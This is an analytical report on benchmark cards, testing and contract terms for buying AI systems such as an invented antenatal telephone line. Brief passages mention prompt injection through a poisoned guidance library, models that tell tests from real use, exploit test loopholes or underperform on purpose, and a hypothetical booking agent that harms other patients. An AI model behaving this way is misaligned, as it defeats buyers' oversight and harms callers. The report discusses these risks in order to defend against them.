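ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule removed 14 criteria instead of 34, but still eliminated the model-card requirements. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and some parts take effect on 1 January 2027. Vendors may keep supplying the information, but hospitals that want it will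 have to ask for it.

The repeal doesn't show that model cards failed. A year is very little time to demonstrate a clinical benefit, and the administration wanted fewer rules on AI anyway. But ONC's first objection is reasonable. Disclosure costs developers money, so people who want to require it should be able to show that somebody reads it and makes a better decision. Supporters of benchmark cards can't show that yet either, and would be wise to collect the evidence before asking a regulator to make the card compulsory.

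### How a gap of 0.02 became a recommendation

Any one-page summary has to leave things out, which can make weak evidence look strong. Asadpour (2026), in *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages*, found an example in a set of three computer voices for Central Kurdish. The developers had trained each voice on recordings of one person. They then collected 3,101 ratings from 88 listeners, who scored how close the speech was to a real human's from 1 to 5.

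| Source of the voice | Original recordings | Computer voice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman reading audiobooks | 4.42 | 4.08 | 0.34 |
| Man in a studio | 4.40 | 4.06 | 0.34 |
| Man reading audiobooks | 4.34 | 4.01 | 0.33 |

In their paper, the developers called the woman's voice "marginally better". The model card, which most people see before downloading the files, is much firmer. It describes the voice as having "achieved the highest overall subjective score" and as suitable for general-purpose applications.

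The first claim is true, since 4.08 is higher than 4.06. But the confidence intervals for individual categories of speech were between ±0.14 and ±0.19, and the gap is still too small to support the ranking if the categories are pooled. Even if listeners had divided all 3,101 ratings equally among the three computer voices, and every rating were independent, the margin of error on the gap would be about ±0.09, more than four times the gap.

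The ratings also can't show why one voice came first. Each computer voice scored about a third of a point below the recordings it was trained on, so the three voices finished in the same order as their sources. Listeners may have preferred the woman's voice or her way of reading. The studio voice scored higher on an automatic measure of signal quality, with 4.00 against 3.04 on text similar to its training material. Someone building a screen reader might reasonably choose the studio voice instead.

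Asadpour warns that developers who follow the recommendation will make one narrator's habits the default sound of synthetic Kurdish. The suggested correction is to use the paper's own phrase, "marginally better", and add a line saying that each voice came from a single speaker. This would barely lengthen the model card, so lack of space wasn't the main problem here.

The antenatal line's vendor could do the same thing with a stressed result of 78% against a rival's 77%. If each product were tested on 1,200 independent calls, the margin of error on that one-point gap would be about 3.3 points. "Best under difficult conditions" would be true of the test, but it would be much more useful to tell the committee that the two products performed about the same.

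### Should the card give a verdict?

One reason to include a verdict on the card is that readers want one. City staff asked for thresholds and outside vetting, and policy readers asked for clear takeaways. A small ministry may also have nobody who can work out what an interval of 47% to 74% means for its clinics. If a qualified person has already worked this out, leaving the answer off the card seems unreasonable.

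If the card left out the verdict, the committee would still hear one from the vendor. Johnson and colleagues found that sales representatives had considerable influence over how city employees saw AI products. When a vendor says its product is ready for every district, a card marked "pilot only" gives a junior official something to cite in reply.

However, readers may stop once they have an answer. One participant in the study by Sokol and colleagues would first read a card's overview and description of the data, and said these would be enough to decide whether a benchmark was useful. That participant had experience evaluating models and was being interviewed about documentation, so a committee member with several bids to read is unlikely to be more thorough.

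Verdicts also get shorter as people repeat them. The tester might write "pilot only, in one district, with a nurse listening to language A calls at the hill clinic". The minister might hear only "approved for a pilot", and a year later the vendor's brochure might call the line "government approved".

Reuel and colleagues avoid the problem by giving no grades or pass marks. This makes sense for their records, which cover thousands of models that people might use for almost anything, because no single verdict could suit all those uses. That objection to verdicts is weaker for a card about one telephone line in one country, as long as the ministry that will use the line sets the floors and chooses the verdict.

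On balance, the card should keep its verdict but put the most important condition in the same sentence. "Pilot only, with a nurse on all language A calls at the hill clinic" is still short enough for a busy reader, and it is harder to quote misleadingly than "pilot only" alone.

### How to test the card on buyers

A donor could test whether this works with a fairly simple experiment. Procurement staff would choose between two invented telephone lines for a district that has no nurses on duty. Researchers would randomly give each person ordinary sales brochures, benchmark cards without verdicts, or the same cards with verdicts.

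One of the lines should have a deliberately misleading verdict of "scale candidate", with conditions that make clear it depends on nurses to take the calls it can't handle. If people who saw the verdict chose this line more often than people who saw the same card without it, the verdict would be making them overlook the conditions. A fourth group could see the verdict and the condition in the same sentence, to check whether that solves the problem.

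The researchers should also ask each participant which callers would get the worst service and why. People can like a card and still misunderstand it, and the existing studies mostly recorded what people liked.

Such an experiment would need many more participants than the earlier studies had. It would take about 90 people in each of four groups, or 360 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of people choosing the better line. Recruiting them could take longer than running the test. Many of the cities that Johnson and colleagues approached required employees to get permission even for an interview.

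## What does the card leave out?

A ministry that read only the antenatal line's card would not learn how long callers wait for a reply, what each call costs, or whether the vendor keeps the recordings. Of the eleven fields Pant and colleagues propose, five describe the product and its setting, three give results, and three cover failure handling, evidence and rollout. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023) draws on procurement checklists from the Canadian government and the World Economic Forum, whose technical criteria include data quality, privacy, fairness, monitoring and oversight. The card touches on fairness and oversight but has no field for the other three.

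Some of the missing facts would take one line each on the card. Others, such as the phone line's security or its effect on callers' health, need a separate study or document.

### Gaps that one line could fill

All the entries in this table are invented.

| Missing fact | A line for the antenatal card |
|---|---|
| Sample size and interval | Stressed result: 936 of 1,200 calls; 95% interval 76–80% |
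| Test date | August 2026 |
| Tester | The vendor ran the calls; a midwife hired by the ministry marked them |
| Response time | 95% of replies start within 4 seconds on a basic phone |
| Cost | $0.40 per call, including unneeded handovers |
| Present service | Nurses answer 60% of calls and get 90% of those right |
| Shutdown rule | Switch off after two dangerous answers in a week |

Pant and colleagues want vendors to document what would trigger a shutdown, but the card has no field for this, just as it has none for severe conditions. The test date matters because both software and medical guidance change. A line that passed in August could still give a dose that the ministry withdrew in October.

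The card also omits response time, another of their core measures. For speech and chat systems, they recommend the 95th-percentile latency, the time within which 95% of replies arrive. Speed can matter more than a better test score. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes during a visit and warns them of likely mistakes. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, chose GPT-4o for it partly because the model was fast. Speed mattered because a warning was awkward to act on once the clinician had explained the treatment to the patient.

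The software's price can be a small part of the total cost. In a later trial of AI Consult, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, put the language model's cost at $0.04 per patient, excluding the service around it. Suppose the antenatal line's software costs $0.10 per call. Under difficult conditions, 15% of calls go to a nurse unnecessarily, at $2 each, which raises the cost to $0.40 per call, or about $0.51 per successful call. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) recommends reporting cost per unit of outcome in this way, and checking the cost of bandwidth, retraining and dependence on one vendor before a large rollout. Many public agencies would need help with these calculations. According to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk "expensive failures" without smarter AI procurement, new report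 warns*, they often buy AI tools without the expertise to vet prices or the capacity to manage the tools afterwards.

A comparison with the current service can change the decision. If nurses answer 60% of calls and get 90% of those right, 54 callers in 100 now get a correct answer, so a line that succeeds 78% of the time is a clear improvement. If the nurses had time for every call, 90 in 100 would get a correct answer, and the same line would be worse.

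The buyer should also consider cheaper software. Before Penda had AI Consult, it built simple decision trees into its records system to remind clinicians of the guidelines. Together with other quality work, these raised adherence from 40% to over 90% within a year. If an AI tool is compared with care at clinics that had no reminders, it might get credit for an improvement that decision trees could have made.

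### Cost, fairness and energy in other evaluations

Public benchmarks will rarely help a buyer fill in the cost line. In January 2026, Rystrøm and colleagues found no agent benchmark that met all their public-sector criteria: realistic public-sector tasks, linked into a whole process, with cost and fairness reported. Of the 1,304 papers, only 20.7% reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness, and one reported both. Only eight benchmarks tested a whole process specific to the public sector, in areas such as courts, climate finance and logistics.

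An AI model did most of the labelling, and the researchers checked a sample against their own labels. The two sets matched closely on cost and fairness, so those shares are fairly dependable. The model labelled fewer papers as public-sector work than the researchers did (15% against 24%), so it may have missed some relevant benchmarks. A benchmark card would do better than most of these papers on fairness, because it has a field for the worst-served group, but it has the same gap on cost.

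The German evaluation MÖVE is closer to what a public buyer needs. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) compared 39 language models on energy use, how much their makers disclose, and knowledge of German parties' positions. No model came first on all three.

| Dimension | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated energy per query | 0.647 watt-hours | 40.6 watt-hours |
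| Disclosure score, out of 42 | 18 | 38 |

The energy figures differ by a factor of 63. They are estimates based on each model's size and the length of its answers. When a model's maker kept its size secret, the researchers had to assume one.

Energy would add little to the antenatal line's costs. At one query per call, 10,000 calls a month would use between about 6.5 and 406 kilowatt-hours. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, that would cost between $1 and $81, whereas unneeded handovers could cost $3,000. Energy use would be worth including on the card for a national service with many millions of queries, or for a clinic that runs its own server on solar power.

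*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), the longer paper on the evaluation, reports that German public bodies often choose models because of media coverage or a preference for domestic suppliers. But in the evaluation, European models were no more accurate about German parties' positions than non-European ones. An American model and a Chinese model tied for the top score, 67.1%. A ministry should likewise require a local firm to show that its phone line can handle calls in the local languages.

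### When better outputs do not improve outcomes

The card leaves out outcomes, meaning what happens to people after they use the system, such as whether a woman with heavy bleeding reaches hospital in time. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks measure only immediate outputs, such as a correct answer on the phone, and that learning about longer-term effects requires studying people as they use the system. Even the card's workflow metric stops when the call ends, so it misses cases where a caller gets a correct referral but has no transport.

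The 2025 study of AI Consult found fewer clinical errors but no clear improvement in patient outcomes. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients of clinicians with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the underlying model.

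Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial in 16 Penda clinics, with 103 clinical officers (clinicians with a three-year diploma) and 9,691 patients. Experts again preferred the notes and treatment plans of officers who had the tool. Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those officers' patients, compared with 2.0% of patients seen by officers without it. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, but the 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08 included no effect.

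The plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the trial doesn't show that the tool is useless. The researchers had planned for a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, and had too few patients to detect a smaller benefit. Still, a buyer who expected the fall in errors to mean far fewer sick patients would have been disappointed.

Some trials have measured outcomes and found a clearer result. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI support in breast screening with about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. So the researchers also counted cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with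 AI support and 1.76 without, which showed that AI-supported screening was no worse by this measure. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

### How staff respond to the system

Staff behaviour may explain part of the gap at Penda. In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's most serious alerts and judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's response clinically justified in only 284 cases. A card that reported only the quality of the alerts would have shown 92% and left out how officers responded to them.

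Staff may also not use a tool at all. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers an earlier period at Penda, when clinicians used the AI tool in 46.8% of consultations. By the last month, one clinic was using it in 80.6% of consultations and another in 40.7%, so a test in the first would be a poor guide to the second.

Behaviour also changes over time, sometimes for the better. Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits whose first alert was serious fell from 45% to 35% during their study, which suggests clinicians were learning to avoid the mistakes.

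The opposite worry is that people lose skills they no longer practise. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who began using AI routinely in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. When they then worked without it, they found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. But *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use, and found no significant loss of skill. It counted larger polyps rather than adenomas, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. The question is still open. A ministry that relies on nurses when the phone line breaks down should check now and then that they can still handle the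 routine calls.

### Rare harms, attacks and private data

Rare harms are hard to rule out, as the small samples in Utah's acne pilot showed. Even if a midwife found no dangerous answers in the antenatal line's 2,200 test calls, the line could still give about 14 dangerous answers a month if it took 10,000 calls a month. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000 at 95% confidence, the tester would need about 30,000 calls with no dangerous answers. Trials have the same problem. Agweyu and colleagues found no serious harm caused by AI Consult, but estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions.

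Ordinary test calls are also weak evidence about security, because an attacker looks for the one input that works. Someone with access to the line's library of medical guidance might add a document containing an instruction that the language model follows. The usual check is red teaming, in which people try to make the system misbehave. A vendor shouldn't print the detailed findings on a public card, since they would help attackers, but it could state there who did the red teaming and when.

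One software developer interviewed for *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) wanted a card to state what data a system accesses, whether that data is used for training, and how long it is stored. Those facts might fit on a line or two, but the privacy protections behind them need more space and depend on the product. Agweyu and colleagues removed names, contact details and identity numbers from clinical notes before the notes reached the language model. Removing identifying details is harder for a telephone line, because a recorded voice can itself identify the caller.

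### Systems that act over many steps

The proposed card's application types are speech, chat, vision screening and "other". An AI agent would usually fall under "other", for which Pant and colleagues give no stress tests or core measures.

Suppose the vendor upgrades the antenatal line so it can book clinic appointments. It might book the right appointment for one caller by cancelling another woman's. A workflow metric that checked only the caller's booking would count this as a success. Handing the case to a nurse may not help because, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, an agent can take several consequential actions before a person notices.

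A buyer of an agent that manages appointments needs to know which actions it can take without approval, which of those actions staff can undo, and what record it leaves. The tester should also check the whole appointment book after each test call, including entries the agent had no reason to change.

### The crash-test argument

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, raise an objection that would apply even to a card with no gaps. They are writing about regulation, but their argument carries over to procurement:

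1. Regulators want to use AI benchmarks like crash tests, as proof of safety before a product goes into use.
2. A crash test supports predictions about crashes that nobody has staged, because engineers understand what causes the damage. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand one at any lower speed.
3. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI models. A model can pass a test by picking up on accidental patterns in the questions, and nobody knows which details of an input will change its answer.
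4. Passing a benchmark therefore gives no assurance about behaviour outside the test, and no way to put a limit on the risk.

A model's safety score can depend on how the test requests are worded. One study took 160 dangerous requests from a safety benchmark, wrote each in 20 ways that changed details such as capital letters but not the meaning, and tested 11 models on all the versions. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points with the wording, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by 20. The models were fairly small, and most buyers would now use stronger ones, for which the size of the effect may be different.

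The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. Crash tests don't have this problem, because a car can't change its behavior when it's being tested. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, also cites research showing that developers can make a model underperform on purpose in a test.

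### Can testing work without a theory?

**Statistical assurance.** A tester can estimate how often a system fails without knowing why, just as pollsters can predict an election without a complete theory of how people vote. If the antenatal line's test calls are a random sample of real calls, the 92% success rate and its interval apply to the thousands of similar calls that nobody tested. This holds even if the system is sensitive to wording, provided the sample includes the many ways real callers phrase their questions.

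*READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for approving AI agents, limits this kind of assurance to the version tested and the kind of work the test cases represent. However, the result still has value if the calls change modestly. If an outbreak of a new disease accounts for one call in ten, and the line fails all of those calls but handles the rest as before, it will still succeed about 83% of the time.

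Statistical assurance is a good answer to the crash-test argument for claims about average performance on ordinary calls. It gives only weak support to the claim that nobody can trick the line into giving dangerous advice, because attackers don't choose their inputs at random. It also fails if the model behaves differently during tests.

**Field evidence.** Doctors prescribe some medicines that nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that patients do better on them. The Kenyan and Swedish trials provide the same kind of evidence about AI. Staff were treating or screening real patients, which avoids much of the gap between test and real use.

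But without a theory, it is hard to know how widely a trial's result applies. Penda's clinics are private and urban, and already had high standards, so the tool might help more in a rural public clinic, or staff there might ignore it. Trials are also slow. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled patients in the spring and summer of 2025 and published in June 2026, by which time much better models than GPT-4o existed. Field evidence is the strongest reply when a purchase closely resembles the trial, and it weakens as the product and the setting change.

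A buyer can also monitor for problems after rollout instead of trying to predict them all. Suppose a midwife grades 200 randomly chosen calls each month, and the ministry investigates if 146 or fewer succeed. If the line's success rate fell from 78% to 70%, this check would have about an 84% chance of catching the fall in the first month. If the rate stayed at 78%, the check would raise a false alarm about one month in 20.

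Monitoring works much less well for rare harms. If one call in 10,000 ends in a dangerous answer, a monthly sample of 200 has only a 2% chance of including one. By the time monitoring catches a problem, some callers have already received bad advice.

Stanovsky and colleagues' proposal depends partly on monitoring. They would require human oversight and audits of what the system does in practice for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, but only clear warnings to users for low-risk ones. Human oversight also needs testing. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from an AI misled even physicians trained to use AI. The nurse who listens to the hill clinic's calls could be misled too, so before the pilot starts, the ministry should play her some recorded calls with deliberate errors and count how many she catches.

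## How can a card be made binding in a purchase?

A benchmark card describes a past test and doesn't commit the vendor to future results. If the antenatal line succeeded in 78% of stressed calls in August and succeeds in only 60% next March, the vendor hasn't broken a promise. To hold the vendor to the results, the ministry has to write them into the tender and the contract.

### What to fix at each step

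The entries in the last column are invented.

| Step | What the ministry fixes | Entry for the antenatal line |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Who will call, from where, and what service they get now | Four languages at three clinics, mostly on basic phones; 54 callers in 100 now get a correct answer |
| Tender | Groups, stress conditions, scoring rule and floors | Twelve groups of 100 calls; noise and signal as measured at the clinics; 75% under stress, 65% for the worst group |
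| Scoring of bids | What happens when a bid misses a floor or leaves it unresolved | A miss excludes the bid; an unresolved floor limits it to a pilot contract |
| Acceptance test | The release, the calls and the payment that depends on them | Release 2.3, new calls, 20% of the set-up fee held back |
| Contract | Exact version, re-test triggers and remedies | An annex listing every part of release 2.3 |
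| Renewal | The date of the decision and the evidence for it | A new card two months before the contract ends |

The tender should list the groups and the stress conditions so that vendors can prepare for the right languages and decide whether to bid. It must also state the floors, because a losing bidder would have good grounds to complain if officials set them after seeing the scores. It should not include the test recordings.

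The tender must also define its measures. Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals*, a guide for procurement teams, warns that non-experts sometimes confuse accuracy with precision, and that precision can trade off against recall. For urgent referrals, precision is the share of referred callers who needed urgent care, and recall is the share of callers needing urgent care whom the line referred.

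Suppose 50 of 1,000 callers need urgent care. One line urgently refers 45 of them, along with 90 callers who don't need it. Its recall is 90%, its precision is 33%, and its accuracy is 90.5%, because it sorts 905 callers correctly. Another line never refers anyone urgently, so its recall is zero, but its accuracy is 95%. A tender requiring "at least 92% accuracy" would exclude the first line and admit the second.

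Testing every bidder fully would be expensive, since a midwife would need 100 hours to mark the calls for each product. The ministry could use the vendors' own cards to choose two or three finalists, then run its own test on those. It should keep a record of how it scored each bid, as the guide also recommends.

The acceptance test comes after the ministry picks a winner and before it pays in full. It checks that the line on the ministry's phone number performs like the one in the bid. The contract has to say what happens if the result is unclear, because even a good product is fairly likely to get an unclear result. At least 930 of 1,200 stressed calls must succeed for the whole confidence interval to be above the 75% floor. If calls are independent, a line with a true success rate of 78% would pass only about two times in three. The contract could allow one repeat and count both sets of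 calls together, which would raise the chance of passing to about 93%. Repeats need a limit because a vendor that could retest indefinitely would eventually pass by luck.

The invented card ended with "pilot only", and the contract can be limited to a pilot too. The ministry would sign for three months in one district, with an option to extend if the line meets the conditions in the card's last entry. If it doesn't, the contract ends without anyone having to prove that the vendor did anything wrong.

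### Why a card expires

The card's results are for release 2.3. A new speech recogniser can make them out of date, and so can a new sentence in the prompt. For example, an instruction to be more cautious can send hundreds more callers to the nurses, though the vendor might consider it a routine improvement.

Changes to the retrieval data are easier to overlook because the ministry often makes them itself. When it revises its antenatal guidance, the line may start to mix old and new advice, or fail to find the new passage because callers use different words. The old test results no longer cover those questions, even though the software is the same.

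A full test after every change is impractical. If the guidance changed monthly, full tests would take 1,200 hours of a midwife's time a year. The size of the test should therefore depend on the size of the change.

### A re-test clause for the antenatal line

The clause below is invented. It is a starting point for a lawyer, who would have to fit it to local procurement law.

> 1. Annex A lists the exact speech recogniser, language model, prompt, search settings, handover rules and guidance library in release 2.3.
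> 2. The vendor gives the ministry 30 days' notice before changing anything in Annex A, and keeps the accepted release running until the ministry accepts the change.
> 3. The ministry's tester runs the test that Annex B sets for that kind of change. The vendor provides access to the new version on an ordinary telephone number.
> 4. The tester compares the new version with the last release that passed the full test.
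> 5. If the new version fails, or the vendor introduces it without notice, the vendor restores the accepted release within 24 hours or sends every call to a nurse. The ministry doesn't pay for calls that an unaccepted version handled.
> 6. If another company plans to retire a model in Annex A, the vendor forwards that company's notice to the ministry within two working days.
> 7. The ministry may order the vendor to remove dangerous guidance at once. The tester then runs the test within five working days.

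Annex B could look like this:

| Change | Test |
|---|---|
| Guidance on one topic | 50 new questions on that topic, with no answer based on withdrawn advice |
| Prompt, search settings or handover rules | 300 stressed recordings, played to both versions |
| Recogniser, language model or new language | All twelve groups, 100 calls each, against the original floors |
| No change for twelve months | The same full test, with new calls |

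Playing the same recordings to both versions makes a small test much more sensitive. Suppose the 300 recordings give these results:

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Release 2.3 succeeds | 210 | 24 |
| Release 2.3 fails | 9 | 57 |

Of the 300 calls, release 2.3 succeeds in 234 (78%) and the new version in 219 (73%), a loss of five points. The uncertainty in that loss comes mainly from the 24 calls that got worse and the 9 that got better, and the 267 calls on which the versions agree have little effect. The standard error of the loss is √(24 + 9 − (24 − 9)²/300)/300, or about 1.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 8.7 points. The new version is very probably worse, and the ministry should refuse it. If the tester had used 300 different calls for each version and got the same percentages, the interval would have run from about −2 to 12 points, and the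 vendor could have attributed the loss to chance.

Even the paired test can miss a loss of three or four points, which would use up the line's whole margin above the 75% floor. Point 4 of the clause stops such losses from accumulating. If each of five updates lowered the line's score by two points, each might look harmless compared with the one before, but the fifth would be ten points below release 2.3.

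The tester should also add some live calls and replace some of the recordings before the next test, because each test exposes the recordings to the vendor's software.

### The American clause on model changes

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, now has a clause that covers some of the same subjects. It took effect on 19 October 2026, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. GSA adopted it as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing regulations that it can use before formal rulemaking. Officials can also choose to add the clause to existing contracts, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

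The clause covers purchases in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. An antenatal line bought by a federal agency would probably qualify. The clause overrides the vendor's standard terms of service where the two conflict, which matters because those terms often let a vendor change its product at any time.

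Law Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, goes through the provisions most relevant to testing:

- **Access to the successor.** Before discontinuing or replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new models side by side. The minimum period is 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
- **Notice of harmful changes.** The contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that makes performance or truthfulness worse or weakens the model's safeguards. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and the harm found.
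- **Tests by the buyer.** The government may run its own automated benchmarks on the system as its staff use it, and the contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools for this.
- **Records of intermediate steps.** The contractor must provide a summary of the actions and retrieval sources that the system records. A tester could use one to find which passage led the antenatal line to a wrong answer.

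The government can also suspend its use of the model at any time. If it ends a contract because of the contractor's failings, the contractor's liability for the cost of decommissioning the system is capped at 25% of the affected order, as Will reported.

For the antenatal line, 30 days would be enough for a full test, since one midwife would need about 13 working days to mark 1,200 calls. Fifteen calendar days include only about 11 working days, so she would need help to finish in that time. But "reasonable efforts" is weaker than a guarantee of access, and the ministry should try to get a firm commitment.

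The seven-day deadline is less useful because it starts when the vendor identifies the change, so a vendor that doesn't look for problems will have little to report. If the line took 10,000 calls a month and its success rate fell by eight percentage points, about 190 more calls would fail in those seven days, on top of any that failed before the vendor noticed. The ministry's own monthly sample of calls would often catch a fall of that size sooner.

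The contractor has narrower duties when another company controls the model. It must forward that company's retirement notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. Law Zava gives a recent case in which Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. A buyer notified a week later would still have had 54 days' notice. OpenAI scheduled its Evals testing tools to close on the same day as the retirement, so a team that relied on them would have had to rebuild its tests while changing models.

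### What contractors objected to

GSA published two drafts before the final version. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to all GSA contracts for AI capabilities. It would have required contractors to notify the government of material changes in advance, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). The June draft introduced the 30-day and 15-day periods, which the law firm PilieroMazza considered far less burdensome than the original terms. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) noted that the June draft also required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the government could terminate a contract for cause.

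The main complaint about the June draft was that it made companies answerable for models they don't control. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, which sells platforms that run other companies' models, called this "irrational" and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia had the opposite worry, that developers who publish models for anyone to download couldn't meet the obligations, because they may have no relationship with the government and never see its data. Agencies would then lose access to those models. BSA, a software industry group, wanted the clause limited to the developers of language models, with an exception for firms that build and run custom systems for the government.

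GSA largely addressed Nvidia's complaint. Contractors now have to pass the requirements on only to subcontractors that handle government data, but they must still use best efforts to vet those subcontractors.

Palantir's objection is strongest when the customer picks the model and the contractor just hosts it. It is much weaker for the antenatal line, because the vendor chose the language model, built the line around it and sells the result as a finished service. The vendor can't stop the developer from retiring the model, but it can test the replacement, keep a second supplier ready or send calls to a nurse. The ministry can do only the last of these. So it is fair to hold the vendor to the success rate of the whole line, without asking it to guarantee anything about how the model works internally.

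Some people who welcomed the final clause still find parts of it vague. It lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content", among other things. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that people will disagree about what this means, and wanted requirements that contractors and the public can understand (quoted in Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*). A ministry that borrows the testing provision can avoid this problem by naming its measures, such as "65% of calls for the worst group", which a vendor can understand and check before signing.

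### Do any of these rules require a card?

As lawyers and reporters describe it, the GSA clause gives the buyer rights to documents and tests, and the buyer has to decide how to use them. The clause doesn't require a one-page summary of test results or a worst-subgroup result, and it doesn't set minimum scores.

The EU AI Act comes closer in content. Article 13 makes the provider of a high-risk system supply instructions for use, which must cover:

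- the system's intended purpose;
- its accuracy, including the metrics, and its robustness and cybersecurity, along with known circumstances that could affect them;
- where appropriate, its performance for the specific people or groups on whom it is meant to work;
- the changes to the system that the provider planned in advance, and the arrangements for human oversight.

A provider could use a benchmark card to present some of this. But the Act requires information that is concise, complete, correct and clear, and sets no one-page limit. Complete instructions for a medical system would be much longer than a page. The Act doesn't specify how severe the stress test should be or require a rollout verdict, and the words "where appropriate" leave room to argue about which groups need a separate result.

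Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as emergency triage, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Buyers in the EU should check which date applies to their type of system. They should also write the disclosures into the contract, so that they bind the vendor from the day it signs, even if the system turns out not to be high-risk.

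The ministry could put the card's floors and the re-test clause in the annexes to the EU's model contractual clauses for AI. These voluntary clauses turn many of the Act's requirements into promises from the supplier to the buyer, and the annexes set out details such as the agreed level of accuracy. Public buyers can attach the clauses to an ordinary contract, which still has to cover matters such as payment and liability. There is a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems.

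### Buyers with little bargaining power

A US agency can insist on terms that a small health ministry can't. A large technology company might rather lose the ministry's business than give it 30 days' access to a new model. No ready-made remedy exists yet. In August 2026, the Center for Global Development said it would spend the next year consulting people in procurement, market design, government and industry. It plans to develop tools that help governments buy better AI products and give companies a reason to make them.

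A weak buyer should focus on the rights it can use with the least cooperation from the vendor. Anyone can test a telephone service by calling it and marking the answers. The ministry can keep ownership of the phone number so it can redirect calls to nurses or a rival product without asking the vendor. It can also sign for one year instead of five, since refusing to renew is much easier than winning a dispute over a breach. The Open Contracting Partnership recommends putting rollback and incident procedures in the contract and checking that the product can exchange data with existing systems, which makes it easier to leave the vendor.

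Buyers have more influence when they ask for the same thing. The GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet, a short vendor form, shows that this can work for local governments. Hundreds of public organisations have used it, so a vendor can fill it in once and reuse its answers in many bids. But wide use doesn't show that the form leads to better purchases, since Kuehnert and colleagues found that many vendors gave no performance results.

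The buyer could use the FactSheet as the opening questionnaire and the benchmark card for the finalists. The buyer should then attach both to the contract and make the vendor confirm that they are accurate. If a vendor could lose the contract over a false statement, it will probably define a vague accuracy figure more carefully or withdraw it.

Several ministries could also share a test by agreeing on a scoring rule and a set of stress conditions. Each would add 300 calls from its own worst-served district. Donors could fund the shared part and refuse to pay for a national rollout until the results are available.

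### Is the testing worth its cost?

Suppose a full test costs $10,000, including the recordings, travel and marking. Without it, the ministry might buy a line that gives five more wrong answers per 100 calls than the alternative. At 10,000 calls a month and $20 per wrong answer, that mistake would cost $10,000 a month, or $120,000 over a one-year contract. The test is worth paying for if it has more than a one-in-twelve chance of preventing the mistake.

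In general, the test pays for itself if

*q* × *d* × *V* × *W* > *C*

where *q* is the chance that the test prevents a bad purchase, *d* is the difference in the rate of wrong answers, *V* is the number of calls over the contract, *W* is the cost of a wrong answer and *C* is the cost of the test. With a 10% chance, the break-even point is about 8,300 calls a month. If a wrong answer costs $100, it falls to about 1,700. A single clinic with 200 calls a month couldn't justify the full test on either assumption, and might instead have a midwife make 50 calls over a couple of afternoons.

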